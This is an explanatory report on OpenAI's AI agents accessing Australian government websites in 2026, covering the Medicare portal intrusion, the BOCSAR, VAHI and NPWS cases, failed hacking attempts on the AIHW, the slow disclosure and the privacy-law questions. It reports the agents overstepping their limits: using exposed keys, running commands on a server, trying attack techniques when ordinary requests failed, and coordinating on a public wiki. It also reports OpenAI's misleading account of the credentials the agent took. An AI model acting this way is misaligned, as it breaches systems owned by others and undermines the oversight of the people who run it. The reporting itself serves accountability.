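OpenAI does not mention a password or key, so the model probably got the unpublished summary statistics by querying the service directly. For example, the application's page might show the outline of every recorded fire in a park. The software behind it might also be able to count the fires or add up the hectares burnt in each decade, even if the page has no button for either. OpenAI has not published the model's queries, so this is an inference, but it would explain why the results were summaries rather than files or internal documents.

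If that is what happened, the statistics may not have been secret, even though they were unavailable. Anyone with a full set of outlines could calculate the total area of a park's fires, and the model would only have had the server do the arithmetic. The case would be more serious if the totals included records that the department had withheld from the public, because no visitor could have calculated those totals. OpenAI's statement does not specify whether they included such records.

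Some news reports make the data sound more restricted than OpenAI's statement does. ABC News paraphrases the company as saying that the statistics were not publicly available from the department, but OpenAI said only that they "weren't publicly available through the service". The department might publish the same figures elsewhere, such as in an annual report or a spreadsheet.

### The New South Wales investigation

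The NSW Premier's Department announced the incident on 2 October, a day after OpenAI reported it. Xinhua, reporting the announcement, wrote that a rogue agent "entered" the application, whereas OpenAI says that its model "queried" the service. Both words could describe the same requests, although "entered" suggests a break-in and "queried" suggests unexpected use of the service.

观察者网 reports that a technology supplier is helping the environment department and the state's cyber security agency assess the impact. If the supplier built or maintains the application, it would know which queries the service accepts and what records it keeps of them.

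By 2 October, the investigation had found no unauthorised access to personal information. OpenAI also told ABC News that "the results we reviewed" did not show that the model had retrieved any. These were not two thorough, independent checks. The state had known about the incident for only a day and may have been relying largely on what OpenAI had told it, while OpenAI's statement covered only the results it had reviewed. The conclusion is still probably correct, because summaries of past fires are unlikely to contain much about people.

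The Premier's Department reported its finding before the assessment was finished. Besides personal information, a complete assessment would need to cover what the model requested, whether the service refused any of those requests, and whether other visitors had used the same method.

OpenAI said that after finding the activity, it carried out urgent technical and legal reviews, then notified the premier's office and the Australian Signals Directorate. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacts organisations when it identifies potential effects on their systems, and that a notice does not mean there was a security incident. The New South Wales government nevertheless treated the activity as a breach.

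### Whether the agents passed a barrier

In this comparison, a barrier is an access control that makes a website refuse a request from a member of the public. A rule in a website's terms of use does not count, because the server still responds to requests that break the rule.

By this definition, OpenAI's account does not describe the model passing a barrier at BOCSAR. The Crime Mapping Tool gives visitors the credentials their browsers need, so anyone who opened the map could have made the same requests and presumably would have received the same logs. BOCSAR must have known this about the credentials, since the map could not load its data without them, but it is much less likely to have known that they could also be used to retrieve operational logs.

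The NPWS case looks similar, except that OpenAI does not mention credentials. The model requested totals from the fire-history service and received them. It is harder to say whether this would have surprised the owner. Staff may have known that the software could calculate totals and seen no reason to prevent it, because old fire statistics are not obviously sensitive.

Of the three, VAHI is the most likely to have had a barrier. A system that requires a key normally turns away anyone without one, and OpenAI's agents got in by finding a key. The barrier was weak because they did not have to guess or forge the key, but a system is still restricted when its key is easy to find. If VAHI deliberately gave the key to every visitor, however, its system worked like BOCSAR's and there was no barrier to the public.

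| Site | What the agents needed | Was there a barrier? | What could change this assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOCSAR | Credentials that the public tool supplied | Probably not | Evidence that the system had refused the model's requests for jobs or logs |
| VAHI | An exposed access key | Probably, but a weak one | Confirmation that VAHI had issued the key for public use |
| NPWS | No credential that OpenAI mentions | Probably not | Evidence that the service had blocked queries for totals |

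These assessments rely partly on the fact that OpenAI does not report any of the three systems refusing a request before giving the agents data. Its descriptions are brief, and it might not have thought a refusal worth including. However, OpenAI did report failed attempts to bypass controls at the AIHW, in the same list as the BOCSAR and VAHI incidents, and it would be strange to disclose those but hide successful attempts at the state agencies. If the agencies kept their server logs from June, they should be able to check, because logs normally record refused requests as well as successful ones.

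Journalists and security specialists had a similar argument about the Medicare portal before OpenAI revealed that its model had run commands there. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived code that the portal directed requests to an address that did not require a login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the event was "a hack in the normal sense of the term". OpenAI's later disclosure made that doubt much less persuasive for Medicare, but the doubt still applies to BOCSAR and the NPWS, where the agents may only have sent requests.

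Still, an agent should not request everything that a website will return. The absence of a barrier is relevant to BOCSAR's security, but it does not show that the model behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI wanted its models to work from published statistics, not unpublished maintenance logs. A person who came across such a log while looking up crime rates would probably realise that something was wrong with the website, and a considerate person would tell the agency.

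Huamani and Burke report that Transluce, an AI research lab, also found agents using American government websites in unintended ways, including those of states such as California, Texas and New York. The agents sometimes broke explicit usage policies. Transluce could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI, but its findings suggest that agents often go beyond the intended uses of public websites, sometimes without breaking in.

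OpenAI also ruled out more for some sites than for others. In the American case, it said it had found no use of credentials belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission and no evidence of a compromise or vulnerability. For the AIHW, it said there had been no system compromise. The BOCSAR and VAHI entries in the same list include assurances only about the records of individuals. OpenAI may have left out a statement about compromise because it saw a weakness in both systems, or because it thought the agencies should make that judgement. The omission is not an admission that the agents compromised either system.

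The agencies would need different fixes. VAHI could cancel the exposed key and keep its replacement on a server, where visitors cannot read it. BOCSAR would have to restrict what data its credentials can retrieve, or put its own server between the public and the API to pass on only the requests the map needs. Replacing the credentials would help little, because the map would expose the new ones too. The NPWS could limit its service to the queries its page makes. It could also decide that the fire totals are harmless and publish them.

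## How the list of sites became known, and why counts differ

OpenAI told all five agencies about these weaknesses. The list of sites grew as OpenAI reviewed its old records and decided whom to tell. Reporters' totals differ because they counted at different times or counted different things.

### OpenAI's search through its own records

The review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face break-in covers 50 petabytes of records, or roughly 50 million gigabytes, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI calculated that one person reading that much plain English at 240 words a minute, without sleeping, would need about 66 million years. That figure is correct if each word takes up six characters, including the space after it. Much of the material is probably web pages and program code that the agents fetched,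 which nobody would need to read word by word.

AI models therefore do much of the sifting. They run on about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, and the review costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. That is about $3 per chip per hour, roughly what cloud companies have charged to rent out high-end chips, so the figure probably covers computing but not staff.

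OpenAI says it is working back through the records month by month. At the October hearing, Jason Kwon said the review would extend to November 2025, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The company is looking for cases where models changed websites or took actions involving passwords, API access or other credentials.

Those criteria may help explain why OpenAI did not find the NPWS case until 29 September, about six weeks after the other four. OpenAI's description of the fire-history service mentions neither a credential nor any change to the site, so a search for passwords and altered pages could easily have missed it. The Guardian attributed the delay to the huge amount of data OpenAI had to get through. A case can remain in the records for months before the review reaches it, and outsiders cannot easily judge how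 many cases the models miss.

By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It says it leans towards notifying an organisation whenever its models' activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information may have been meant to be public. A spokesperson told Martin that the company was dealing with the most serious incidents first and expected the review to take months.

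### A dated record of the disclosure

Much of what is known about September comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a request from Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia. Information Age arranged the main ones into a timeline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds dates from OpenAI and the Guardian.

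The table counts days from the Australian date of the Medicare intrusion. The entry for 19 September is calculated from the nine days given in the tabled documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia and notifies the Victorian Department of Health | 83 |
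| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | Its cyber security staff begin testing the reported flaw | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and Services Australia tells the ASD | 88 |
| 18 September | OpenAI notifies BOCSAR | 91 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the intrusion | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
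| 24 September | Albanese announces the intrusion, and OpenAI notifies the AIHW | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and names four agencies | 101 |
| 1 October | OpenAI tells the NSW government about the NPWS site | 104 |
| 6 October | Kwon appears before a parliamentary committee | 109 |
| 23 November | Gallagher tables the documents | 157 |

The public learned of the intrusion 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done. Australia remained unaware for at least 29 more days, until the email reached Services Australia, and the public learned 14 days after that. The first two figures are limits because OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by 12 August but may have found it earlier.

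OpenAI also took weeks to notify the other agencies named in September. It found the activity in mid-August and told the Victorian health department about four weeks later, BOCSAR about five weeks later and the AIHW almost six weeks later.

### Why OpenAI waited

In its post of 28 September, OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. Kwon told the committee much the same. The reason has some merit, because a vague warning from a foreign company can lead an agency to shut down a service unnecessarily, and OpenAI was trying to work out what had happened on many sites at once.

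The Medicare email does little to support the policy, though. After investigating for four weeks, OpenAI sent five paragraphs and an offer of further evidence, and the email was wrong or misleading about whether the model had obtained credentials. Services Australia did not need a full account to act. Its staff confirmed the flaw a day after they began testing. An earlier warning would have let them do so in August, instead of leaving the flaw open to others while OpenAI investigated.

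Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and called how it did so unacceptable. ABC News reports that he raised both objections with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI had written to an address that Services Australia keeps for cyber security tip-offs from the public. Agencies set up such inboxes so that people who find a flaw can reach the technical staff who will repair it, and a letter to a minister's office might have taken longer to get to them. But OpenAI was reporting that its own model had exploited a flaw on a government server twelve weeks earlier. That concerned ministers and the national cyber agency as well as the people who maintain the website, and OpenAI could have told all of them at once.

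Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, had met Altman earlier in September. According to Marles, Altman did not mention the incident. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then, so the omission may reflect how news travelled inside OpenAI more than any wish to hide the incident. Still, OpenAI's security team had documented an intrusion into a government system by 12 August, and the company should have made sure Altman knew before he met that government's leaders.

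### The hearing of 6 October

The joint select committee on AI heard from OpenAI at the New South Wales parliament in Sydney. Altman declined to appear and Kwon flew in instead. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

Kwon began with an apology, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) gives as the Guardian reported it. Kwon said the models had accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to", which is a little more guarded than the "not authorised to" in OpenAI's post eight days earlier. Kwon also said this should not have happened and admitted that OpenAI should have handled its response better.

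Kwon accepted most of Albanese's complaints about notification. He said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it needed to go through "all the right channels" to reach several parts of government. The post had already acknowledged that OpenAI should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The NPWS case was an early test of whether OpenAI meant this. OpenAI informed both the state government and the ASD after a 48-hour review. Two days is a great improvement on 29, and the notice went to people who could act on it. But the case came the week before the parliamentary hearing, when OpenAI was at the centre of a public scandal in Australia. Its handling of a minor case at a quieter time would be better evidence of a lasting change.

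At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had looked for similar access to Australian government systems and found none. He added that it would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which Pearlman took as a dig at OpenAI. Anthropic's claim was untested in Australia because the company had found no case there to report.

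### Nine days inside the government

The tabled documents reflect less well on the government than Albanese's announcement did. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September. Services Australia's cyber security team found it at 2.12pm on Friday, almost 36 hours later, during what the agency calls a daily sweep of the inbox. A sweep during working hours on Thursday should have found it, so the team either missed the email that day or did not check.

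Testing began after the weekend, on Monday, when Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked overnight, and Services Australia notified the ASD on Tuesday, the day the team confirmed the flaw. Press reports in September had found no explanation for those five days. Based on the documents, the agency seems to have waited until it was sure. OpenAI had also waited, for much longer but for a similar reason.

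The news took about four more days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the federal response to major cyber incidents, had not known until then either. Nor had the National Office of Cyber Security, which supports the coordinator, or Australia's AI Safety Institute. This is odd, because the ASD already knew, and a confirmed intrusion by an experimental AI agent clearly concerned all three. Perhaps Services Australia and the ASD first treated the email as a report of a software flaw and only gradually recognised the larger event behind it. The email was worded as a notice about a "security vulnerability", which would have encouraged that reading.

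Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email offering a briefing arrived. Asking sooner would have taken little effort, and the government was responsible for some of its own uncertainty before that day's technical briefing.

Albanese announced the breach two days after the briefing. According to the documents, government staff had worried that OpenAI might announce it before the government was ready. So OpenAI's plans probably influenced the timing, as did the state of the investigation.

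These delays do not offset OpenAI's, which lasted at least twice as long, at a time when only OpenAI knew of the problem. The nine days even lend some support to Albanese's complaint about the inbox. If OpenAI had also written to the ASD and the coordinator on 10 September, they would not have had to wait for Services Australia to read, test and pass on the message.

### A duty to report AI incidents

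Australia is considering whether to make companies report cyber security incidents that involve AI. Existing data breach law mainly covers personal information, which OpenAI says its agents did not obtain. At the hearing, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a reporting duty. The federal government has set up a taskforce on the breaches, and Information Age reports that the affair has put the government in a stronger position to pursue AI safety legislation in 2027.

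OpenAI is also setting up its own taskforce. Stanciuc says its members will be local experts who do not work for the company, and that they are due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year.

A deadline that runs from the moment a company discovers an incident would have shortened the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the Medicare intrusion, but not the 54 days before it found out. To shorten that earlier period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run, or at least to read the records soon afterwards.

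The threshold for reporting is just as important. OpenAI says it did not notify the AIHW earlier because the agents' access seemed consistent with public access, which put the activity below its disclosure thresholds. It did not say in its post what those thresholds are. If the law let companies judge seriousness for themselves, another company could also treat a failed attempt to get past a government agency's security as below its threshold. A rule that covered every failed attempt would send agencies too many notices, so a sensible middle course would be to require a report whenever a developer's own agent tries to defeat a security measure on a government system, whether or not it succeeds. That rule would cover the AIHW case but not an agent that only downloaded public tables.

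### What outside researchers found

While OpenAI was searching its private records, other people found traces of its agents in public records. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published their evidence in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* on 23 September, American time, the day of Albanese's announcement. The group included people from Transluce, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two companies, Corridor and AIUC.

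Researchers studied a web security service that opens a web address on a user's behalf and records what it finds. Security staff use it to check suspicious links without visiting the pages themselves. Agents with restricted internet access had used the service to fetch pages for them. Many of the resulting records are public, so the researchers could see what the agents had requested. They released a dataset of tens of thousands of these requests.

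The first activity that the researchers attribute to agents with reasonable confidence dates from 6 March 2026 and has no connection with Australia. An agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics and tried more elaborate methods as each one failed. It requested the data directly, then went through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. The researchers also found weaker signs from November 2025, when something made bursts of requests for Thai government data and for historical statistics on theme parks.

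Hacking attempts appear later, against three targets. Agents probed the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25 and 26 May, the public statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the AIHW's interactive charts on 20 and 21 June. Some summaries mention "activity since March" together with "an Australian health agency", meaning the AIHW, so readers can easily think that agents were attacking Australia in March rather than June. *Rogue Agents Investigation* can be misread in the same way, because its introduction refers to activity that targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September.

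At all three sites, the agents were doing ordinary research tasks and resorted to hacking after normal methods failed. They used standard attack techniques, which try to make a website's software reveal or run something it should not. That is more serious than getting round a block on automated visitors, which is what OpenAI's vague statement about the AIHW might mean. Cable and colleagues saw only a few attempts and no sign that any had worked. They caution that their records are incomplete, and that agents might have succeeded through private scans or other routes.

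They connect the AIHW attempts to OpenAI because the attempts shared targets, tactics and timing with a group of agents that the company had already confirmed as its own. This evidence is circumstantial, but OpenAI has since strengthened it. A spokesperson told Martin that much of the activity overlapped with cases already under review, and the company acknowledged failed attempts at the AIHW in a post on 28 September.

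A second investigation followed a few days later. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 hours of work by the security company Asymmetric Security, again using only public data. The company found searches for health and prescription statistics from the AIHW, and signs that agents had probed a wider set of organisations, including the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, the company concluded that public information alone could not rule out access to sensitive data. Some of its evidence comes from earlier researchers' archives, so the two investigations do not fully confirm each other.

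One message in that archive is particularly relevant to the Medicare case. Agents had been leaving messages for each other on a public wiki, and on 21 June one of them asked for help with AIHW data. It was looking for exact Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme figures for Victoria's local government areas, the districts run by local councils. Two days earlier, an agent had entered the Medicare portal while working on a very similar question about skin medicines in Victorian communities. The message shows that at least one agent with much the same task still lacked the figures after the break-in. It does not prove that the intruder failed to get them, because several agents may have been working on the same question separately.

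The tabled documents describe an agent failing at the AIHW and then moving on to Medicare, but the attempts that the researchers recorded came more than a day after the Medicare intrusion. Agents probably tried the AIHW both before and after the intrusion, with only the later attempts appearing in the public records.

OpenAI notified the AIHW on 24 September, Australian time, as the researchers' report naming the institute came out. Outside scrutiny and Albanese's announcement may both explain the timing, but it is impossible to say which mattered more.

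### Four, five or six sites

OpenAI's post named four agencies, the number in Stanciuc's headline. That list was complete when OpenAI published it, but the NPWS case added a fifth agency within the week. On 6 October Information Age wrote "at least five", which is the most careful count because the review was still going on.

ABC News wrote on 2 October that OpenAI had revealed a hack into a "second Australian government agency". That is wrong as a count of agencies, because OpenAI had named four several days earlier. ABC News appears to have counted public announcements and treated everything disclosed in September as one. Xinhua also used "second" for the NPWS case, but correctly, because it was referring to breaches in New South Wales, where BOCSAR's had come first.

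According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian described the fire-history site as the sixth Australian government website that OpenAI had notified someone about since September. Only five are publicly named: the Medicare portal, the AIHW, BOCSAR, VAHI and the NPWS. The count of six may include another site that has not been named publicly.

There may be no sixth site. The Victorian case involves both a department and an agency within it, and a reporter working from a list of notices could have counted them separately. Three days after the Guardian's article, Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had discovered no events involving Australian websites beyond those already publicly known. This also suggests that there was no unnamed sixth site, although Kwon might have considered it publicly known because the Guardian had included it in its count.

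OpenAI may instead have privately notified another agency about something small. The company says it sends notices when the significance of an incident is unclear, so a site it notified was not necessarily breached. A double count seems somewhat more likely, but the evidence is thin, and only the count of five can be checked against named sites.

The sites' names are settled, but the total depends on what a person counts. The AIHW affects the total most because its case involved failed attempts and apparently public data.

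| What is being counted | Sites | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in OpenAI's post of 28 September | Medicare portal, AIHW, BOCSAR, VAHI | 4 |
| All sites named publicly, including a failed attempt and apparently public data | The same four and the NPWS | 5 |
| Named sites, leaving out the AIHW | Medicare portal, BOCSAR, VAHI, NPWS | 4 |
| Sites that returned material they do not offer to ordinary visitors | Medicare portal, BOCSAR, NPWS, and possibly VAHI | 3 or 4 |
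| Sites where OpenAI says its model ran commands | Medicare portal | 1 |
| Sites in the Guardian's count of notifications | The five named sites and one unidentified | 6 |

The two totals of four in the upper half of the table include different sites, so "four" in two articles may not refer to the same sites. "Five" is accurate for sites on which OpenAI's agents did something the company had not intended. It is too high as a count of sites that lost non-public data, because it includes the AIHW. Saying that the agents "hacked" five government websites stretches the word to cover a failed attempt and queries that a service simply answered.

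The fire-history application appears to be the latest Australian site that OpenAI has disclosed. On 6 October Kwon said the company would adjust its approach if it found more. It was then still working through records going back to November 2025.

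## What kinds of data were exposed

According to OpenAI, its agents obtained statistics, settings, logs, program code and credentials from the sites, but no records about individuals.

In this table, "obtained" means OpenAI has said its agents received the material, "not obtained" means it has denied this, and "not stated" means it has done neither.

| Kind of data | Medicare portal | AIHW | BOCSAR | VAHI | NPWS |
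|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Obtained | Obtained, apparently public | Not stated | Obtained | Obtained |
| Configuration | Obtained | Not stated | Obtained | Obtained | Not stated |
| Logs or metadata | Not stated | Not stated | Obtained | Not stated | Not stated |
| Source code or internal files | Obtained | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Credentials | Obtained | Not stated | Obtained, but the site supplies them to visitors | Obtained (an exposed key) | Not stated |
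| Records of individuals | Not obtained | Not obtained | Not obtained | Not obtained | Not obtained, in the results OpenAI had reviewed by 2 October |
| Source of the claims | OpenAI's post, in Gibson; for configuration, its email, in Information Age | OpenAI's post, in Gibson | OpenAI's post, in Gibson | OpenAI's post, in Gibson | OpenAI's statement to ABC News |

Many cells are marked "not stated" because the information isn't known. OpenAI described most of the sites in only a few sentences. At the Medicare portal, for example, the model also reviewed "technical system information", which could include logs.

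OpenAI says its model was using BOCSAR's Crime Mapping Tool to research crime statistics, but its list of what the system returned doesn't include any, which leaves an odd-looking gap in the BOCSAR column. The model probably did receive some, since the tool exists to supply them, and OpenAI may have thought public statistics weren't worth listing.

The Medicare credentials are more worrying than those from BOCSAR and VAHI because the model retrieved them only after gaining non-public access to the service.

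### Non-public data and personal information

Non-public data is data that the agency's website does not make available to ordinary visitors, whether or not it concerns individuals. A table stops being non-public when the agency puts it online.

Section 6 of the federal Privacy Act 1988 defines personal information as information or an opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual, whether or not it is true or recorded in a material form. It doesn't have to include a name. A hospital record with a birth date, a postcode and a rare disease may fit only one person, whom an acquaintance could recognise. State privacy laws, which define the term similarly, cover state agencies such as BOCSAR.

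Whether information is personal is a separate question from whether it is public. The name of an agency's director on its website is personal information, but it is public. A patient's history of Medicare claims is personal and non-public. The burglary totals that BOCSAR publishes for a suburb are public and not personal. Unpublished totals of the land burnt in a national park are non-public, but they are not personal information because they describe land and fires.

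Accounts differ on whether the data accessed on the fire-history application was public. Geelan (2026), in *Another AI hack as Altman's OpenAI steals NSW government data*, describes it as public information, although the title says it was stolen. OpenAI says the agent accessed summary statistics that the service did not offer to the public. Geelan may have been thinking of the fire records that the state does publish. In either case, the data was not about people.

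### Reports that suggested patients' records were involved

In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese says that the agent entered a statistics portal containing non-sensitive information and accessed "both public and non–public files". "Non-public" files can include source code and lists of files as well as medical records. Readers who saw only the headline could reasonably have worried about the records of their own visits to the doctor.

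The agent entered one server that publishes statistics about Australia's universal healthcare system. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) describes this much too broadly as a breach of the system itself.

Smalley and Greig come closest to a factual error when they write that the Medicare portal contained "private information". This is correct if they meant non-public information, but readers usually take "private" to mean "about a person", and nothing that OpenAI or the government has said supports that meaning. Smalley and Greig correctly report that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. They add that the breach was still significant because most Australians deal with Services Australia. Most Australians do, but that doesn't show whose data was on the agency's statistics server.

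According to EconoTimes, the government said directly that the portal is separate from the systems that handle Medicare claims, payments and personal information. This is better evidence than the hints in ministers' earlier remarks, but it does not show whether the credentials the model retrieved would have worked on those other systems. Only Services Australia can say whether they would have.

### The assurance that nobody accessed personal information

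OpenAI and Australian ministers have given this assurance many times, sometimes saying that the records were not accessed and sometimes that no evidence of access was found. The two statements are easy to confuse, but the second only reports the result of a search, so its value depends on how good the search was.

The difference can be put in numbers. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an intruder read personal records, and let *d* be the chance that a search would detect it if it had happened. When the search finds nothing, the remaining chance that the intruder read the records is:

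p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose *p* is 10 per cent. If the search would catch nine cases in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If it would catch only three in ten, the chance is still about 7 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why "no evidence" can be much more reassuring after a thorough investigation than after a hasty one.

In its email of 10 September, OpenAI was cautious about ruling out access to personal information. Albanese was also cautious on 24 September, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" and that investigations were continuing. Richard Marles was much firmer the same day. According to Xinhua, he told reporters that "no individual's medical data was accessed here" and that the system had "not been in any way compromised".

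The second half of Marles's statement is hard to reconcile with the email the government had received from OpenAI two weeks earlier. A server is compromised, in the ordinary sense of the word, when an outsider can run instructions and create a file on it. Marles may have been referring to Medicare as a whole. Even so, nothing indicates that he had better evidence than Albanese, and the forensic investigation was still under way.

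OpenAI's post of 28 September contains both a firm and a more cautious statement about access to records. In its list of sites, the company says of Services Australia that "individual patient or client records were not accessed". Further down, in Gibson's account, it says only that its review to date has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed. The cautious statement is more reliable because an unfinished review cannot establish that no records were accessed.

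#### A narrower promise than it sounds

OpenAI also changed which kinds of data its assurance covered. In its email, it said it had found no evidence of access to "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". In the list it published on 28 September, it ruled out access to patient or client records, individuals' crime records, individual medical records and identifiable survey responses, but not to personal information in general.

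The Privacy Act's definition of personal information is wide enough to cover programmers' names and staff usernames, even though exposing them would rarely hurt anyone. Programmers often put their names in comments in source code, such as the code taken from the Medicare portal, and BOCSAR's logs may include staff usernames. OpenAI's agents may well have received some of this minor personal information. OpenAI may have chosen its later wording for this reason, but a simpler explanation is that it was answering Australians' question about their medical records.

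#### Whose records support it

OpenAI's statements are based on its own records of what its models sent and received. These records are good evidence of what data were exposed, since any patients' details a server returned should appear in the text the model received. The records would be less complete if a model copied a large file and opened only part of it, because the rest might never have appeared in that text.

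The agencies can check OpenAI's records against their own server logs, which usually show how much data the server sent but often not what the data was. A large reply with no match in OpenAI's records would be a reason to worry.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published the results of such a comparison. For each site, the outside evidence stands as follows:

- At the Medicare portal, Services Australia has confirmed that the flaw existed. SBS News reports that the forensic investigation was also meant to establish which other government systems the incident had affected. It was still going on 20 October, according to EconoTimes.
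- For the fire-history application, the New South Wales government had found no unauthorised access to personal information, as Xinhua reported on 2 October. Its inquiry was then a day old.
- For the AIHW, BOCSAR and VAHI, the public assurance comes from OpenAI alone.

The model probably obtained no patients' records. They are much harder to overlook than a password, because they would usually fill a table with columns for dates, treatments and identity numbers, and the government has said that the portal is separate from the claims systems. The best reason for doubt is that OpenAI gave the same assurance about credentials in its email as it did about patients' records, and the assurance about credentials was wrong. Confirmation by an outside investigator would make the conclusion more certain.

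### Why data about nobody can still matter

Security specialists commonly judge an incident by its effect on three properties of a system. Confidentiality means only the right people can read its data. Integrity means its data and programs are as the owner intended. Availability means it works when people need it. An assurance about personal information covers only part of confidentiality.

The risk from an exposed credential depends on what it gives access to. A database password may be harmless if the database contains only published tables and accepts connections from a single server, but it is dangerous if the account can read other databases or somebody has reused the password elsewhere.

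Exposed source code is harder to recover from than an exposed password, because the owner cannot just change it. Someone with a copy can study how the program handles input and look for more flaws without sending the server any requests, so the owner sees no suspicious traffic. The owner has to find the flaws first or rebuild the service. Other agencies that run the same software may have the same flaws. These risks exist even if OpenAI misuses nothing. Its records of the run presumably contain whatever the model read, including the credentials, so the company now has to protect them from thieves and from its own staff.

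The files that the model wrote to the server raise a question about the integrity of the Medicare figures. If an intruder altered the program that builds the tables, it could produce wrong totals, and researchers and journalists who trust the figures might cite them for months before anyone noticed. There is no report that this happened, but OpenAI's assurances in its email, as Information Age quotes them, do not cover changes to existing files. Services Australia could check by comparing the server's files with a backup from before 19 June.

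The statistics deserve a closer look too, because "aggregate" does not always mean "anonymous".

### Recovering a withheld number by subtraction

Health agencies often leave very small counts blank in their tables, a practice statisticians call suppression. If a table showed that only two or three people in a small town received a certain medicine, neighbours might be able to work out who they were.

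A blank cell is not enough if the table also gives a total. In this invented example, the agency withholds any count below five:

| Area | True count | What the agency publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easton | 27 | 27 |
| Milford | 18 | Withheld |
| Weston | 3 | Withheld |
| Whole district | 48 | 48 |

The agency withholds Weston's count because it is below five. If only that count were missing, anyone could calculate it as 48 − 27 − 18 = 3. To prevent this, the agency also withholds Milford's count, although 18 is above the threshold. Readers of the published table can then calculate only that the two towns together have 48 − 27 = 21 patients.

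Suppose the agency has also prepared an unpublished table for Milford's hospital, which gives the town's count as 18. Someone with both tables can again subtract, taking 18 from 21 to get Weston's count of 3, even though the unpublished table contains no names, no row for any individual and no information about Weston.

Further tables can narrow the group. If one shows that two of Weston's three patients are women, the third is a man. A neighbour may know who he is, perhaps because he has mentioned the medicine, and could then learn his dose from a table of doses by sex. The totals would then be information about a reasonably identifiable individual.

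Publishing rates does not remove the problem, because anyone can use public population figures to convert a rate back to a count. In a town of 2,000 people, a rate of 1.5 patients per 1,000 residents is 3 patients.

No source reports that OpenAI's agents or anyone else recovered a withheld count from this data. The risk still matters because at least some of the agents were looking for figures on small areas, where counts are small. OpenAI describes the statistics from the Medicare portal and VAHI as aggregate, and Marles called the Medicare data "aggregated medical statistics", according to Xinhua, but neither has said whether any of the unpublished tables included counts that the agency would normally withhold. The two agencies could check this quickly if they know which tables the agents took.

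If the settings from VAHI's system included the rule for hiding small results, someone could use that rule to narrow down a withheld number. For example, when an agency withholds only counts from one to four, a blank has four possible values.

### The Notifiable Data Breaches scheme

Part of the Privacy Act requires organisations to tell people about certain data breaches. This part, the Notifiable Data Breaches scheme, began in February 2018. It covers federal agencies and most businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million. An organisation must notify the people at risk, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, when:

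- someone gains unauthorised access to personal information that the organisation holds, or the organisation wrongly discloses or loses it;
- a reasonable person would conclude that this is likely to cause serious harm to at least one of the people concerned; and
- the organisation has not managed to prevent that harm by acting in time.

An organisation that suspects such a breach must take reasonable steps to finish assessing it within 30 days. Services Australia found OpenAI's email on 11 September, so if the email had given it grounds for suspicion, it would have had until about 11 October. But OpenAI had written that it found no evidence of access to personal information, so the agency could reasonably have decided that the 30 days had not begun.

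Based on the facts OpenAI and the government have given, the Medicare and AIHW incidents probably fall outside the scheme. Aggregate statistics, program settings and source code are not normally personal information. Even if the code contained a programmer's name, serious harm to that person would be unlikely. Who obtained the information also matters under the law, and OpenAI does not appear to want to use it against anyone.

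The retrieved credentials are the hardest item to fit into the scheme. A password that one program uses to connect to another is not information about a person, so its theft does not by itself require an agency to notify the public, even if the password protects millions of records. The duty to notify arises if someone uses the password to reach those records, or if the agency suspects that someone has.

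The scheme would not have made OpenAI report sooner either, because the duty to report falls on the organisation that holds the information, here Services Australia or the AIHW, not on the company whose agent got in. The agencies did not know there was a breach to assess until OpenAI wrote to them. Xinhua reports that the government's taskforce will consider whether current laws suit the new capabilities of AI, and this reporting rule does not suit them well.

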